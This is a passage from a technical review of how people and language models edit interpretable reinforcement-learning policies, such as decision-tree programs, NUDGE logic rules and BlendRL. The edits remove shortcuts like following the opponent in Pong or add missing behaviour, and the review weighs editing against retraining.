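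Kohler and colleagues replaced `opponent.y` with `ball.y` and left the rest of the program unchanged. Suppose the ball is at *x* = −0.30 and *y* = 0.60 and the agent's paddle is at 0.30. Then *d* is −0.30 and the ball is left of 0.05, so both versions reach the edited line. In the original game, the opponent is near the ball's height. In LazyEnemy, the opponent may still be where it hit the ball, say at 0.10.

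| | Original game | LazyEnemy |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's height | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Move of the unedited program | Up | Down |
| Move of the edited program | Up | Up |

In both games, the edited program makes the move that the unedited program makes in the original game. If level is near −0.6, this move brings the paddle closer to the ball.

The threshold of 0.25 can stay because the two heights are nearly interchangeable in the original game. A high correlation alone would not guarantee this, since two quantities can correlate perfectly and still differ by a constant or a factor. But suppose the program rescales each height to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The typical difference between two heights with correlation *ρ* is then

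√(2(1 − *ρ*)) = √(2 × 0.004) ≈ 0.09,

using the 99.6% that Delfosse and colleagues measured. That is about 4 pixels on the screen. The old and the new test would give different answers in only about 2 to 3% of situations in the original game, most of them when the ball is close to the threshold anyway.

The threshold would have to change if the two features had different scales or reference points. For example, if the program measured positions in pixels from each object's top edge, a ball level with the middle of the paddle would have a larger *y* than the paddle. It would also have to change if the new test used a different kind of quantity. In the Kangaroo example, replacing the player's position with the distance to the ladder changes the threshold from 132 to 0.

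Kohler and colleagues report that, without retraining, the edited program performed equally well in the original game and its performance did not drop on LazyEnemy. They used a version of the game that sometimes repeats the previous action at random, so the program could not have succeeded by playing a fixed sequence of moves.

This was an easy case, however, because the unedited program relied mostly on the ball and did not use the opponent once the ball was past the middle of the screen. After a wrong move on LazyEnemy, it therefore still had some time to correct its position before the ball arrived.

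### What one tree shows about another policy

The SCoBots tree of Delfosse and colleagues uses the opponent for fine positioning and the ball only as a rough guide. The INTERPRETER program does nearly the reverse. Both came from object-based networks trained on Pong with PPO, which might suggest that the SCoBots network learned the shortcut and the INTERPRETER network mostly avoided it.

The trees alone don't support that conclusion, because when two cues almost always agree, a tree can reproduce the oracle's actions with either. CART picks whichever test separates the recorded actions slightly better, which may depend on the few situations where the cues disagree. An oracle that follows the opponent could therefore produce a tree that tests the ball, or vice versa.

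A distilled program can test very different conditions from the original, as another experiment by Kohler and colleagues shows. They distilled an agricultural expert's rule for fertilising maize in a crop simulator. As they describe it, the rule applies amounts of 27, 35 and 54 at 39, 45 and 80 days after seeding. The distilled program takes exactly the same actions, but it chooses between 35 and 54 by subtracting the plants' biomass from a nitrogen value and comparing the result with a threshold. This works because the plants are much heavier by day 80. If they grew unusually slowly, the program could apply the wrong amount when the expert's rule would still apply the right one.

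Kohler and colleagues present this program as an explanation of the expert's rule and note that its important features fit agronomic principles. The program explains how someone could obtain the same actions, but its complete agreement with the expert on the recorded situations doesn't establish which features the expert used.

Trees also do not always behave like their teachers. On a lunar landing task, Ringer and Tokic's distilled tree scored 233 on average, while its teacher scored 149. They suggest that the teacher had overfitted and that the simpler tree generalised better.

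A tree is therefore direct evidence about its own decisions and only indirect evidence about any other policy. Running a network on LazyEnemy would test whether the network uses the shortcut. Uncertainty about other policies does not matter for an edit as long as the edited program is what will play the game.

### A rule for rescuing divers in Seaquest

In Seaquest, the agent earns points for shooting enemies, and Kohler and colleagues say the game gives no reward for saving individual divers. Their network and the program distilled from it both collected divers but did not take them to the surface. The cause was a wrong reward rather than a shortcut, so neither deleting a concept nor retraining on the same reward would have helped.

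The repair was a rule at the top of a 32-node program:

`if diver_0.x > 0: return "UP"`

Going by the paper's description, `diver_0` is a diver who is already on board. The test presumably works because a missing object has position 0. This convention is easy to get wrong because the program's other tests use rescaled positions, where 0 can be an ordinary place on the screen. For a diver in the water, the same line might mean "the diver is right of centre".

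The share of games in which the agent saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. So a person can write a behaviour that the agent never learned from the reward, if it is simple enough to express with the available objects.

Kohler and colleagues give no game score for the edited program, and the edit could have raised or lowered it. The submarine now surfaces more often, which may keep it from running out of air. But the program stops at the first `return` it reaches, so none of its other rules apply while a diver is on board. Eleven of the thirteen actions in the printed program include firing, but the new rule only moves up, so a submarine with a diver on board neither shoots nor steers around a shark in its path. Returning `UPFIRE`, an action the program already uses elsewhere, would at least let it shoot while rising.

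The rule may also conflict with the rest of the game. According to the Farama Foundation, which maintains the standard programming interface for these games, a submarine forced to surface with fewer than six divers loses one of them. The edited agent heads for the surface with its first diver, so it will rarely collect six. By the paper's measure, a game is a success if the agent brings up one diver, even if it never collects all six.

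Picking up a second diver on the way could cause a different problem. If surfacing removes only one of the two, the condition stays true and the program keeps pressing up at the surface. The paper does not report this, but it would not show up in the rescue rate, because such a game already counts as a success.

A rule that makes the submarine wait for the sixth diver would suit the game better, but the submarine would then need another rule for air. The printed program has no test for oxygen. Kohler and colleagues point out that an agent cannot base decisions on the oxygen level unless the state includes it, and a person editing the program is limited in the same way.

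### Two programs for Tennis

Single trees of 16 to 64 nodes could not match the oracle in Tennis. The agent sometimes plays above the net and sometimes below it, and each side needs a different strategy. Kohler and colleagues therefore distilled a separate 32-node program for each side. A short top-level program checks whether *player.y − enemy.y* is greater than 0 and runs the program for that side.

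The combination did better than a single program of either 32 or 64 nodes. The 64-node program is about the same total size as the combination, so the gain must come from how the program divides the task rather than its length. CART chooses each test for its immediate benefit, so it can miss a first test that is useful only when several more follow it. A person who knows that the players change ends can supply that test. Unlike the other two edits, this one required a new distillation, though not a new oracle.

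### Editing compared with retraining

For Pong, Delfosse and colleagues needed just under six hours to train an agent without the opponent. Changing a line of the program takes seconds, and playing some games to check the change takes minutes. Both approaches begin with a trained network, so editing avoids only the second training run.

An edit also leaves the rest of the program as it was. In the Pong program, one can state exactly when the edit changes the move:

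- the ball is at or left of 0.05,
- *d* is greater than −0.59, and
- the ball and the opponent are on different sides of the 0.25 threshold.

Outside the situations an edit affects, the old and new programs make the same move. Retraining, by contrast, can change any of the network's weights, so the new agent may lose a skill unrelated to the shortcut. In Boxing, for example, the guided agents played worse than the unguided ones after the experts shortened the list of concepts.

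But a small change to the text can still have large effects in play, since one different move leads to different situations later. Comparing the edited policy's actions with those of a good policy is therefore not enough. Zhu and Chang (2026) demonstrated this with hotel prices instead of a game in *When Aggregate Alignment Misleads*. They had several automatic editors change a table of prices to make it more like a benchmark policy, giving them only summaries of how the two policies' prices differed in broad groups of situations.

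One editor used tree search, which tries many sequences of edits and keeps the most promising. Its edited policy matched the benchmark's overall mix of prices more closely than any other editor's did, and it was also the closest when Zhu and Chang applied the policies to situations the benchmark had encountered. Yet it earned only 98.91 per available room, compared with 108.75 for the benchmark, so it must have used many of those prices at the wrong times. For a game program, the corresponding check is to play full games after the edit and report the score.

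Retraining lets the rest of the policy adapt. If an agent can no longer see the opponent's position, training may find a new way of winning points that uses only the ball. An edited program can't adapt this way, so a person has to notice if its other thresholds, which came from an oracle that could see the opponent, no longer suit the new rule. In Pong the old thresholds apparently still worked, because the ball and the opponent were at nearly the same height in the recorded games.

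#### The oracle keeps its shortcut

Editing the program doesn't change the network it came from, so if the network relied on the opponent before, it still does. The repair therefore takes effect only if the program plays the game instead of the network. One practical advantage of using the program is speed. In Pong, it chose an action in about 10 microseconds, while the network took about 330.

The unrepaired oracle becomes a problem when someone uses it again, for example to distil a larger and more skilful program. The new program will copy the old network, and the opponent may reappear in different tests, which the researcher then has to find and edit as well. A record of the earlier edits helps, but the lines they changed may not exist in the new program.

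SYMPOL, the method of Marton and colleagues, avoids this by having no oracle. But further training after an edit could undo it wherever the shortcut still earns as much reward.

Another is to edit the network's weights. *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026) does this for a robot policy that misread its instruction and let go of things too early. The edits came from only six recorded mistakes. For each one, the unedited policy also processed a more explicit wording of the instruction, which served as the teacher. The method then calculates a change Δ*W* to a layer's weights that minimises

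‖*K* Δ*W* − *V*‖² + *λ*‖Δ*W*‖².

*K* contains the layer's inputs under the original wording, and *V* contains the difference that the explicit wording makes to its output. The first term makes the layer respond to the original wording as it would to the explicit wording. The second term keeps the change to the layer small, and *λ* sets the weight of this term. For some layers, the formula must also account for a gate that scales the output.

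Like the Pong edit, this method uses a few identified decisions and a direct change instead of a long training run. But nobody can tell from Δ*W* which other situations it affects, so the paper tests the edits on 49 recorded decisions, including 21 premature releases and 9 cases in which the robot correctly kept carrying. A person can work out which situations the Pong edit affects by reading the program, but games are still needed to measure its effect on the score.

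Transferring the method to a Pong network would also require a teacher, because Pong has no instruction to reword. The edited program might serve as the teacher. A researcher could run it on LazyEnemy, record its moves, and train the network to copy them. Kohler and colleagues did not try this, and it would be slower than editing the program alone.

### Where hand edits fail

Hand editing requires a program that is short enough to read and good enough to use. The Pong program has six tests, and a reader can trace any situation through it in a minute. The Seaquest program is about twice as long, and its tests that mix horizontal and vertical positions are hard to interpret. Adding a rule at the top was possible without understanding the rest of the program, but replacing a shortcut in the middle would require that understanding.

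A tree with 1,024 leaves has 1,023 tests. A script could find and replace every test that names the opponent, but someone would still have to work out what each one is for, because the same replacement may be right in a test that positions the paddle and wrong in one that aims the return. Searching by name would also miss proxies, such as a constant that stands in for a ladder's position.

On some tasks, such as controlling the walking robot Walker2d, no program of readable size is good enough. Even Ringer and Tokic's 1,024-leaf tree earned less than half its teacher's reward on Walker2d. The standard deviation was more than half the average, so many attempts must have done much worse than the average. More leaves might narrow the gap, but they would make the program harder to edit.

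A designer who found a shortcut in such a walking robot could repair the tree, but the robot would then walk much worse than it would with the network. To keep the network's skill, the designer would have to retrain the network or edit its weights.

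## Editing the rules of a logic policy

Each rule in a logic policy gives one reason for one action, and when several rules apply, the policy uses their weights to choose between them. The rules are not ordered, whereas a line in a tree program runs only if the tests above it lead to it. A person can therefore remove or rewrite one rule without changing the text of the others, but the effect of the edit still depends on the weights.

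### How NUDGE picks a move

Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, introduced NUDGE, which learns a logic policy with help from a trained neural network. Two of the rules it learned for GetOut, the game with a key, a door and an enemy, are:

```
0.574: jump(X) :- closeby(O1,O2), type(O1,agent), type(O2,enemy).
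0.291: right_go_get_key(X) :- not_have_key(X), on_left(O1,O2),
                              type(O1,agent), type(O2,key).
```

The number is the rule's weight, and the conditions follow the `:-` sign. The agent should jump if an enemy is close, and go right if it has no key and is to the left of a key. `O1` and `O2` can stand for any object, so the first rule covers every enemy in the game.

NUDGE turns such rules into a move as follows:

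1. A function for each predicate gives every condition a truth value between 0 and 1. For `closeby`, it uses the distance between the objects.
2. NUDGE multiplies the truth values of a rule's conditions, and does this for every combination of objects that could fill the variables. It keeps roughly the highest result and multiplies it by the rule's weight.
3. Several rules can favour the same action, such as going right for the key and going right for the door. NUDGE combines their values *v*ᵢ with *γ* log Σ exp(*v*ᵢ/*γ*), which is close to the largest of them when *γ* is small.
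4. A softmax turns the action scores into probabilities, by raising *e* to each score and dividing by the total.

If an enemy is close (0.9) and the agent is to the left of a key it doesn't have (0.95), jumping scores 0.574 × 0.9 ≈ 0.52 and going right scores 0.291 × 0.95 ≈ 0.28. A similar rule for going left has a weight of 0.315, but its condition is nearly false (0.05), so it scores 0.02. If we ignore the option of standing still, the softmax gives 42% for jumping, 33% for right and 25% for left. The scores all lie roughly between 0 and 1, so the probabilities are close together, and even an action that no rule favours keeps a fair chance if the agent samples its moves.

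NUDGE finds the rules by search. It starts with a very general rule for each action, adds one condition at a time, and keeps the candidates that agree best with the neural network. A candidate *R* gets the score

(1/*N*) Σ *π*_net(*s*) · *π*_R(*s*),

summed over recorded situations *s*. The product is large when the network and the rule favour the same actions. *N* measures how often the rule's conditions hold, so that a vague rule gains nothing by applying everywhere. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the weights.

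Because the search favours rules that agree with the network, it can copy the network's shortcuts, just as distillation and EXPIL can.

### Removing the Pong shortcut from a set of rules

Delfosse and colleagues did not try NUDGE on Pong, but suppose it had produced these rules:

```
0.60: up(X)   :- above(opponent, paddle).
0.60: down(X) :- below(opponent, paddle).
0.30: up(X)   :- above(ball, paddle).
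0.30: down(X) :- below(ball, paddle).
```

On LazyEnemy, the ball might be above the paddle (0.8, against 0.2 for below) while the motionless opponent is below it (0.9, against 0.1 for above). If the agent takes the action with the highest score, the edits have these effects:

| Edit | Score for up | Score for down | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0.54 | Down |
| Delete both opponent rules | 0.24 | 0.06 | Up |
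| Replace `opponent` with `ball` in both | 0.48 | 0.12 | Up |
| Add two ball rules with weight 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.54 | Up |

Deletion works here because the policy already has rules for the ball. Without those rules, every action would score 0 after the deletion and the paddle would move at random, so the editor would have to replace the condition instead.

Adding rules is the least reliable of these edits because the shortcut rule stays in the policy, and the new rule must outscore it. If the ball is slightly above the paddle, giving a truth value of 0.6, the new rule scores 0.48 and the opponent rule again scores higher, at 0.54.

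An editor can also try to switch a rule off by setting its weight to zero, but this is easy to get wrong. The printed weights are the outputs of a softmax over the candidate rules, while NUDGE stores and trains the inputs. Suppose one of five candidates has a stored weight of 2 and the others have 0. The softmax gives the first rule 65% of the total weight. Setting its stored weight to 0 makes all five equal, so it still gets 20%. Deleting it from the list removes it completely but raises each of the others from 9% to 25%. To leave the others unchanged, the editor has to set the rule's weight to zero after the softmax.

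Performance depends heavily on the balance between the rules' weights. In Loot, a game in which the agent collects keys and opens chests, NUDGE scored 5.66. An agent with the same rules but every weight fixed at 1 scored 0.51, about the same as random play. Someone who adds a rule may therefore need to retrain the weights.

Retraining cannot bring back a rule that has been deleted from the list. If the opponent rules are still there, retraining on the original Pong does little to keep their weights low, so LazyEnemy would be the better game to retrain on.

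### Edits made for a changed game

Delfosse and colleagues tested trained NUDGE agents on altered versions of three games without retraining them. In 3Fishes, the agent is a fish that should eat a smaller fish and avoid a bigger one. In the altered version, it should eat green fish and avoid red ones, so the researchers replaced the condition about size with one about colour. They did not change the rules for the other two games.

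| Altered game | Edit | Random play | Neural agent | NUDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3Fishes with colour instead of size | Size condition replaced | −0.64 | −0.37 | 3.26 |
| GetOut with a larger world and five enemies | None | −22.5 | −20.9 | 3.6 |
| Loot with new chest colours | None | 0.56 | 0.83 | 5.63 |

These experiments adapt a policy to a changed game rather than repair a shortcut. Size was the intended cue in the original 3Fishes, and the old rule became wrong only because the researchers changed the agent's task. The edited agent scored higher than in the original game, which they attribute to a small red fish being easier to avoid than a big one. They give no score for the unedited rules in the new version, so the table doesn't show how much of the 3.26 comes from the edit.

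The right replacement also depends on the rule. One printed rule makes the agent dodge a fish that is bigger than itself. Replacing "bigger" with "same colour" in that rule would make a green agent dodge the green fish it should eat, so the rule needs "different colour" instead.

Another printed rule looks like a real fault. It sends the agent left towards any nearby fish on that side, supposedly to eat it, without checking whether the agent is bigger than the fish. Adding that check and measuring the score in the original game would have tested whether editing can repair a faulty rule, although not whether it can remove a shortcut like the one in Pong.

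*Neural DNF-MT* (Baugh, Dickens and Russo, 2025) edits a policy's rules and puts them back into a neural network. After training, the network's weights can be rounded to −6, 0 or 6 so that each unit reads as a logical "and" or "or", and rules can be translated back into weights the same way. In the paper's test, an agent walks down a corridor through three doors to a goal. The task was then changed in two ways. In one version the agent had to operate the goal like a door instead of walking into it, and in the other it had to stand on the goal and operate it. An ordinary network trained on the original corridor failed both versions. The edited rules solved both in the fewest possible steps, and so did the network with the edits put back in, without retraining.

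This is also adaptation, but it would avoid leaving the shortcut in the network after the program is repaired. In Blackjack, however, rounding the network into rules lowered its win rate from 42.2% to 40.8%. The corridor rules are also hard to read because their conditions have names like `a_5`, so the editor has to work out what each one detects.

### BlendRL and the part without rules

Some logic agents also have a neural part, which an edit to the rules does not reach. Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, combined a logic policy that reads a list of objects with a neural policy that sees the screen:

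*π* = *β* · *π*_neural + (1 − *β*) · *π*_logic.

The weight *β* changes from moment to moment according to a second set of rules. In Kangaroo, these rules favour the neural policy when a monkey or a coconut is close and the logic policy when nothing is around. GPT-4o wrote the rules from instructions in plain language, and training adjusted their weights together with the network. Training also penalises values of *β* close to 0 or 1, so that the agent keeps using both policies.

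Suppose someone repairs the logic part of such an agent in Pong, so that it gives "up" a probability of 0.9 when the ball is above the paddle. If the neural part still follows the opponent and gives "up" only 0.1, then with *β* = 0.7 the combined probability is

0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34.

The paddle will probably move the wrong way, and with these numbers it will whenever *β* is above one half. Removing the opponent from the object list wouldn't help either, since it still appears in the neural part's screen input.

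In Seaquest, BlendRL learned a weight of 0.98 for the rule that hands control to the neural network when an enemy is close, and 0.02 for the rule that hands control to the logic policy when oxygen is low. If both conditions hold, improving the logic policy's rule for surfacing would have little influence on what the submarine does.

Switching off the neural part would remove its shortcuts, but would probably also remove much of the agent's skill. The closest evidence comes from agents that Shindo and colleagues trained with the same rules and no neural part. The table also includes scores for the two tree-based methods, SCoBots and INTERPRETER.

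| Agent | Kangaroo | Seaquest | Donkey Kong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural policy alone | 790 | 837 | 2,080 |
| Rules alone (NUDGE) | 3,058 | 64 | 122 |
| Rules and network (BlendRL) | 12,619 | 4,204 | 3,541 |
| SCoBots | 4,050 | 2,411 | 427 |
| INTERPRETER | 1,800 | 1,093 | 1,838 |
| Human reference | 2,739 | 4,425 | 7,320 |

The comparison puts the rules at a disadvantage, because the researchers deliberately did not tell GPT-4o that the agent can punch, shoot or jump over barrels. They wanted to see whether the network would compensate for this omission, and it did.

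The size of BlendRL's lead over NUDGE is uncertain. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* reran both methods in 2026. In Kangaroo, BlendRL scored 1,956 and NUDGE scored 1,522, a difference well within the variation between runs. With all threats removed from the game, BlendRL scored 1,944 and NUDGE 1,967, while a purely neural agent scored 150.

That apparent robustness is weak evidence about the neural part. With no monkeys or coconuts, BlendRL's rules give control to the logic policy, so this variant removes most of the situations where a neural shortcut could do harm. A proper test would keep the threats and change the cue the network might be relying on. In Seaquest without enemies, by contrast, the two methods' scores were far apart. BlendRL averaged 24,756, with an even larger standard deviation, and NUDGE averaged 113.

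One could retrain the neural part on a variant such as LazyEnemy while keeping the edited rules fixed, but the repair would then depend on varied training again.

*Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning using Pretraining with Logical Options* (Ye, Chau et al., 2026) uses rules only at the start of training, to steer a network towards the intended goal. In Kangaroo, three standard neural agents scored about 14,000 each without ever reaching the second floor. After pretraining with rules, two of the three reached the top floor in every test game, and the third did so in half of them. But the finished agent is purely neural, so if someone later finds a shortcut, the agent has no rules to edit. Changing the original rules has no effect until the network is retrained.

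### Rules compared with trees

The main advantage of rules is that they apply to any number of objects. The tree program for Seaquest refers to `diver_0` by name, so a person who wants the same behaviour for another diver has to write another test. NUDGE's jump rule, by contrast, needed no change when the number of enemies in GetOut rose from one to five.

Removing a rule from a logic policy is easier than removing a test from the middle of a decision tree, because every branch below the test depends on it. But the tree's behavior is easier to predict after an edit. In a logic policy, removing a strong rule can let a weaker one that hardly mattered before determine the action.

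Trees score higher than NUDGE in some games. In Seaquest, NUDGE did far worse than either tree method, and missing rules for shooting don't fully explain the gap. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* prints a 16-rule NUDGE policy that includes shooting, but reports a score of only 47 for NUDGE. NUDGE did better in Asterix, where it scored 6,259 with rules supplied by an expert, compared with about 5,000 for SCoBots.

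Rules also depend on predicates, which someone has to define unless the agent invents or learns them. A predicate's definition can contradict its name. For example, BlendRL's printed code for "close by" in Kangaroo returns a higher truth value the further apart two objects are. This may be an error only in the printed version, but an editor who read only the rules would not notice it. Learned predicates carry a similar risk, as GRAIL's ladder relations showed, and Shindo and colleagues point out that training on reward alone could swap the meanings of "left" and "right".

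### Rules corrected after inspection

In more recent work, people have read an agent's rules and corrected them, though for reasons other than a discovered shortcut. The NEXUS agents in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* use rules to choose between neural skills. In Seaquest, the rules send the submarine to the surface if oxygen is low or all the divers are on board. Otherwise, the submarine fights if an enemy is close, and rescues a diver if one is available.

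GPT-4o drafted the rules, and the researchers then corrected them by changing distance and oxygen thresholds, reordering priorities and rebalancing the skills' rewards. Outside games, *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) automates a similar process for scripts that operate office software. One component identifies failures and another repairs the script.

NEXUS needs only four rules and four conditions for Seaquest, compared with 16 rules and 46 conditions in the NUDGE policy, so there is much less to check. When the researchers removed the enemies, the version with fixed rules improved from 2,229 to 9,417, while a version in which a network chose between the skills fell from 2,101 to 0. In Kangaroo, removing the threats reduced the fixed-rule agent's average progress through the level from 84% to 52%.

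The policy is so short because the networks handle the rest of the agent's behavior. If the skill for fighting enemies uses the wrong cue to aim, editing the rules can only reduce how often the agent uses that skill.

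## How well people and language models edit policies

Kohler and colleagues had designed the method that produced the Pong program, and they already knew about its shortcut when they edited it. It is less clear whether someone without that background could find the right line and change it correctly. Several studies of machine-learning practitioners, players of a cooking game and language models come close to testing this, but none asked an outsider to remove a known shortcut from a game-playing agent.

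### Ratings of four Pong policies

Kohler and colleagues surveyed 19 machine-learning practitioners about four policies for Pong: polynomial equations from INSIGHT, a long list of if-then rules from SCoBots, nine weighted logic rules from NUDGE, and a Python program from INTERPRETER. Participants rated each policy from 0 to 10 on four questions, including how easily they could correct it if it played badly. The Python program received the highest ratings, and the logic rules came second.

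These ratings show that practitioners expect the program to be easy to correct, but the survey didn't test whether they could correct it. Participants didn't edit anything, and the form included the instruction "You do not have to carefully read them". The shortcut was visible in the policies they were shown: the Python program tests the opponent's height, and one of the logic rules favours moving up when the opponent's projected height is above the paddle. Asking participants to find and remove these tests would have lengthened the survey only a little and been much more informative.

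The comparison also does not separate the form of a policy from its length and labels. The Python program has six tests, while the SCoBots rules have dozens of conditions. The SCoBots rules keep the console's confusing labels for the moves, whereas the Python program uses UP and DOWN. A short SCoBots tree with clear labels might have done nearly as well as the Python program.

A stricter test of readability is to have people predict what a policy will do. *ReShap* (2026) measured how often and how quickly 50 participants correctly named the action chosen by a decision tree for MsPacman. But someone can follow a tree correctly without knowing which of its tests is wrong. In *Editable XAI* (2026), 14 participants edited rules with a tool for inserting, deleting and changing conditions, but those rules explained a model's predictions and did not control an agent. Participants had to write a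 rule they agreed with while trying to make it more accurate, and these two aims can conflict when there is a shortcut.

### Editing a teammate between rounds

The best evidence about people comes from *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024). Each participant played Overcooked-AI with an AI teammate. In this game, two players share a kitchen and score points by cooking and delivering soups.

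For most participants, a decision tree controlled the teammate. It tested yes-or-no features, such as what each player was holding, and chose whole tasks, such as fetching an onion, which a path planner then carried out. Each branch ended in a leaf that assigned probabilities to tasks. Participants who could edit the tree could add or remove tests, change the feature a test used, and change the tasks or their probabilities. They could expand the tree to 16 leaves and had no time limit.

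Paleja and colleagues assigned 50 participants at random to five conditions, ten to each:

- **Editing:** participants edited the tree between rounds.
- **Automatic retraining:** the teammate trained for five minutes on a model of the participant's recent play, and the participant then saw the resulting tree.
- **Viewing:** participants saw the tree between rounds, but it never changed.
- **Hidden tree:** participants played with the same unchanging tree and never saw it.
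- **Neural teammate:** participants played with a neural network that had trained with a varied set of simulated partners.

Everyone played four rounds in each of two kitchens, aiming to score as high as possible in the last round. In Forced Coordination, a barrier separates the players, so they have to pass items to each other. In Optional Collaboration, each player can work alone, but soups with mixed ingredients earn more, and these are easier to make together.

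The trees started out much weaker than the neural teammates. The scores below come from simulated games run before the experiment. The scripted strategies are fixed programs that control both players.

| Team | Forced Coordination | Optional Collaboration |
|---|---|---|
| Tree and its training partner | 315 | 171 |
| Neural network and its training partner | 403 | 295 |
| Scripted, each player working alone | – | 306 |
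| Scripted, players sharing ingredients | – | 408 |

In Optional Collaboration, participants who edited the tree reached higher best scores than those who only viewed it. Both the participants who edited the tree and those whose teammate retrained automatically improved significantly between the first round and the fourth.

In Forced Coordination, editing brought no significant benefit. The editors' scores tended to fall after the first round and recover by the last. Paleja and colleagues compare this pattern to the early difficulties of human teams, but the scores may have fallen because the first edits made the teammate worse.

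In Forced Coordination, the neural teammate beat all four tree conditions on average, though a few editors outscored everyone who had played with the neural teammate. In Optional Collaboration, it beat every condition except editing, where the difference was not significant. No condition in Optional Collaboration came near the scripted strategy's 408 points.

Participants did not perform measurably better when they saw the tree without editing it than when the same tree was hidden. With ten people per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The trees also had only two leaves in one kitchen and three in the other, so a participant could probably work out most of what they contained by watching the teammate. Reading a policy should be more useful when it contains a shortcut that ordinary play does not reveal.

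Some people were much better at editing policies than others. In Optional Collaboration, participants who were familiar with decision trees improved more and scored higher in the last round, while experience with video games made no significant difference. Ratings of the editing interface averaged 58 with a standard deviation of 28, and some participants rated it above 75 while others rated it below 35. Most participants were engineering students, so the general public would probably find editing harder. Paleja and colleagues suggest letting people describe their edits in ordinary language, checking the edits for logical errors, and simulating the new policy before the next round.

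These participants wanted better teamwork, and the score after each round gave them some idea of whether an edit had helped. An editor of the Pong program gets no such signal from the original game, because the version with the shortcut also wins. The weak starting trees also left a lot of room for improvement. A tree with three leaves has only two tests, so participants were mostly adding missing behaviour rather than searching for a fault. Their task was more like writing the diver rule for Seaquest than repairing the Pong program.

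### GPT-4o as the editor of a readable tree

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, let a language model do the editing in the same cooking game. Their method, Co-π-tree, has no neural network to copy. GPT-4o writes the policy and then improves it:

1. GPT-4o writes one tree that predicts what the partner will do and another that chooses the agent's own action.
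2. It translates both trees into Python.
3. The program plays with an AI partner, and the method records the score and a description of each scene.
4. If the new version scores at least as well as the best one so far, the method keeps it. Otherwise, it returns to the earlier version.
5. GPT-4o reads the current trees and the record of play, picks the one branch that seems to waste the most time, and proposes a change to it for the next version.

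This runs for ten iterations. When new versions stop improving the score, the method makes GPT-4o's output more random, so that it tries less obvious changes. The sampling temperature, which controls this randomness, is

*ϑ* = min(1.2, 0.4 × (1 + log(1 + *u*))),

where *u* counts the versions since the last improvement. It starts at 0.4 and reaches its maximum after seven versions without progress.

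Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of refinement by comparing the finished trees with trees that GPT-4o wrote without feedback. Refinement added 12 to 19 points in four of the five kitchens, less than the 20 points a team earns for one soup. It did not raise the score in the fifth kitchen, Forced Coordination.

The finished trees scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play, the kind of neural teammate that Paleja and colleagues used, in every kitchen and both player positions. The scores in the two papers are not directly comparable, because the partners here were AI agents and the kitchens and scoring differ. But the result suggests that the earlier trees were weak because of how they were trained, and that a readable policy's starting score need not be so far below a neural policy's.

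Zhang and colleagues also print a tree before and after refinement, for a small kitchen called Cramped Room. Its score rose from 160.0 to 186.7, and they attribute this to three changes:

- An agent with empty hands used to fetch a dish whenever a soup was ready. Now it does so only if no pot still needs onions.
- An agent that is holding a dish when no soup is ready now puts it down if a pot is cooking, and picks up an onion if all pots are idle.
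- The agent now expects an empty-handed partner to fetch a dish if a soup is ready and no pot needs onions. Before, it always expected the partner to fetch an onion.

The first change is puzzling because Cramped Room has only one pot. A pot with a finished soup is full, so it should never still need onions when a soup is ready. If the conditions mean what their names suggest, this edit had no effect in Cramped Room, and the improvement came from the other changes or from variation between games.

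The second change contains a mistake. A player can pick up an onion only with empty hands, so an agent holding a dish cannot do what the new branch tells it to. The instructions to GPT-4o had ruled out this error. The method kept the branch because the policy as a whole scored well. The mistake would be harmless if the Python version replaces illegal actions with legal ones, which it may do. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one might not make this mistake, but any editor that accepts changes by total score can still keep a bad edit alongside a good one.

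Selecting by score also misses shortcuts that don't lower the score in the original game, and the prompt directs GPT-4o to look for wasted time. A different prompt might help, since a language model could identify the backgrounds in bird photographs once its prompt defined what to look for.

Refinement may even introduce shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues explain that in the Forced Coordination kitchen, a tree can adapt to one partner's habits, such as when that partner usually leaves an onion on the counter, and then do worse with a partner whose habits differ. This fault is much like following the opponent in Pong. It could explain why ten rounds of editing brought no gain in that kitchen, since each tree was refined with one partner and tested with others.

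### Claude Opus as the editor of a robot's network

The editors in *Distilling Instructions into Weights* worked on a harder policy, a neural network with about 3.35 billion parameters that controls a simulated robot arm. Besides its main repair, the paper reports an experiment with seven sessions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. Each session received one task at which the robot often failed, and could not see the other sessions' work, the paper or the web.

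Each editor first ran the unedited policy on 32 practice episodes. The editor could then inspect the network's internal activity and replay recorded decisions with a different instruction, although the final policy had to work with the original wording. It could build at most two edits, without training or automated search, and had to write down a prediction before testing each one on the practice episodes. It then submitted either one edit or the unedited policy. The researchers scored the submitted edits on 64 new episodes.

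| Task | Successes in practice, of 32 | Submission | Successes in new episodes, of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the cube, then the banana, in the bowl | 4 → 10 | Edit | 11 → 27 |
| Pick up eyeglasses | 12 → 18 | Edit | 18 → 27 |
| Put mustard in the left bin | 6 → 9 | Edit | 8 → 11 |
| Put the cube left of the bowl | 5 → 3 | Unedited policy | – |
| Pick up a flat box | 0 → 0 | Unedited policy | – |
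| Stack three cubes | 16, no edit tested | Unedited policy | – |
| Stack the yellow block on the red one | 13, no edit tested | Unedited policy | – |

Only the first edit passed. It was for the task where the robot misread its instruction and let go of the cube too early. The editor replayed 16 of these early releases with the simpler instruction to put the cube in the bowl, and the robot held on every time, which revealed the misreading. The editor then changed 1,024 numbers in the part of the network that controls the gripper, in a way that mainly affected situations like these.

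Another Claude Opus session, working with the researchers outside the blind experiment, made a better edit, which is the paper's main repair. On a shared set of 64 episodes, the unedited policy succeeded 5 times, the blind editor's version 30 times and the main repair 55 times. Unlike the blind editor's version, the main repair also helped with two other tasks.

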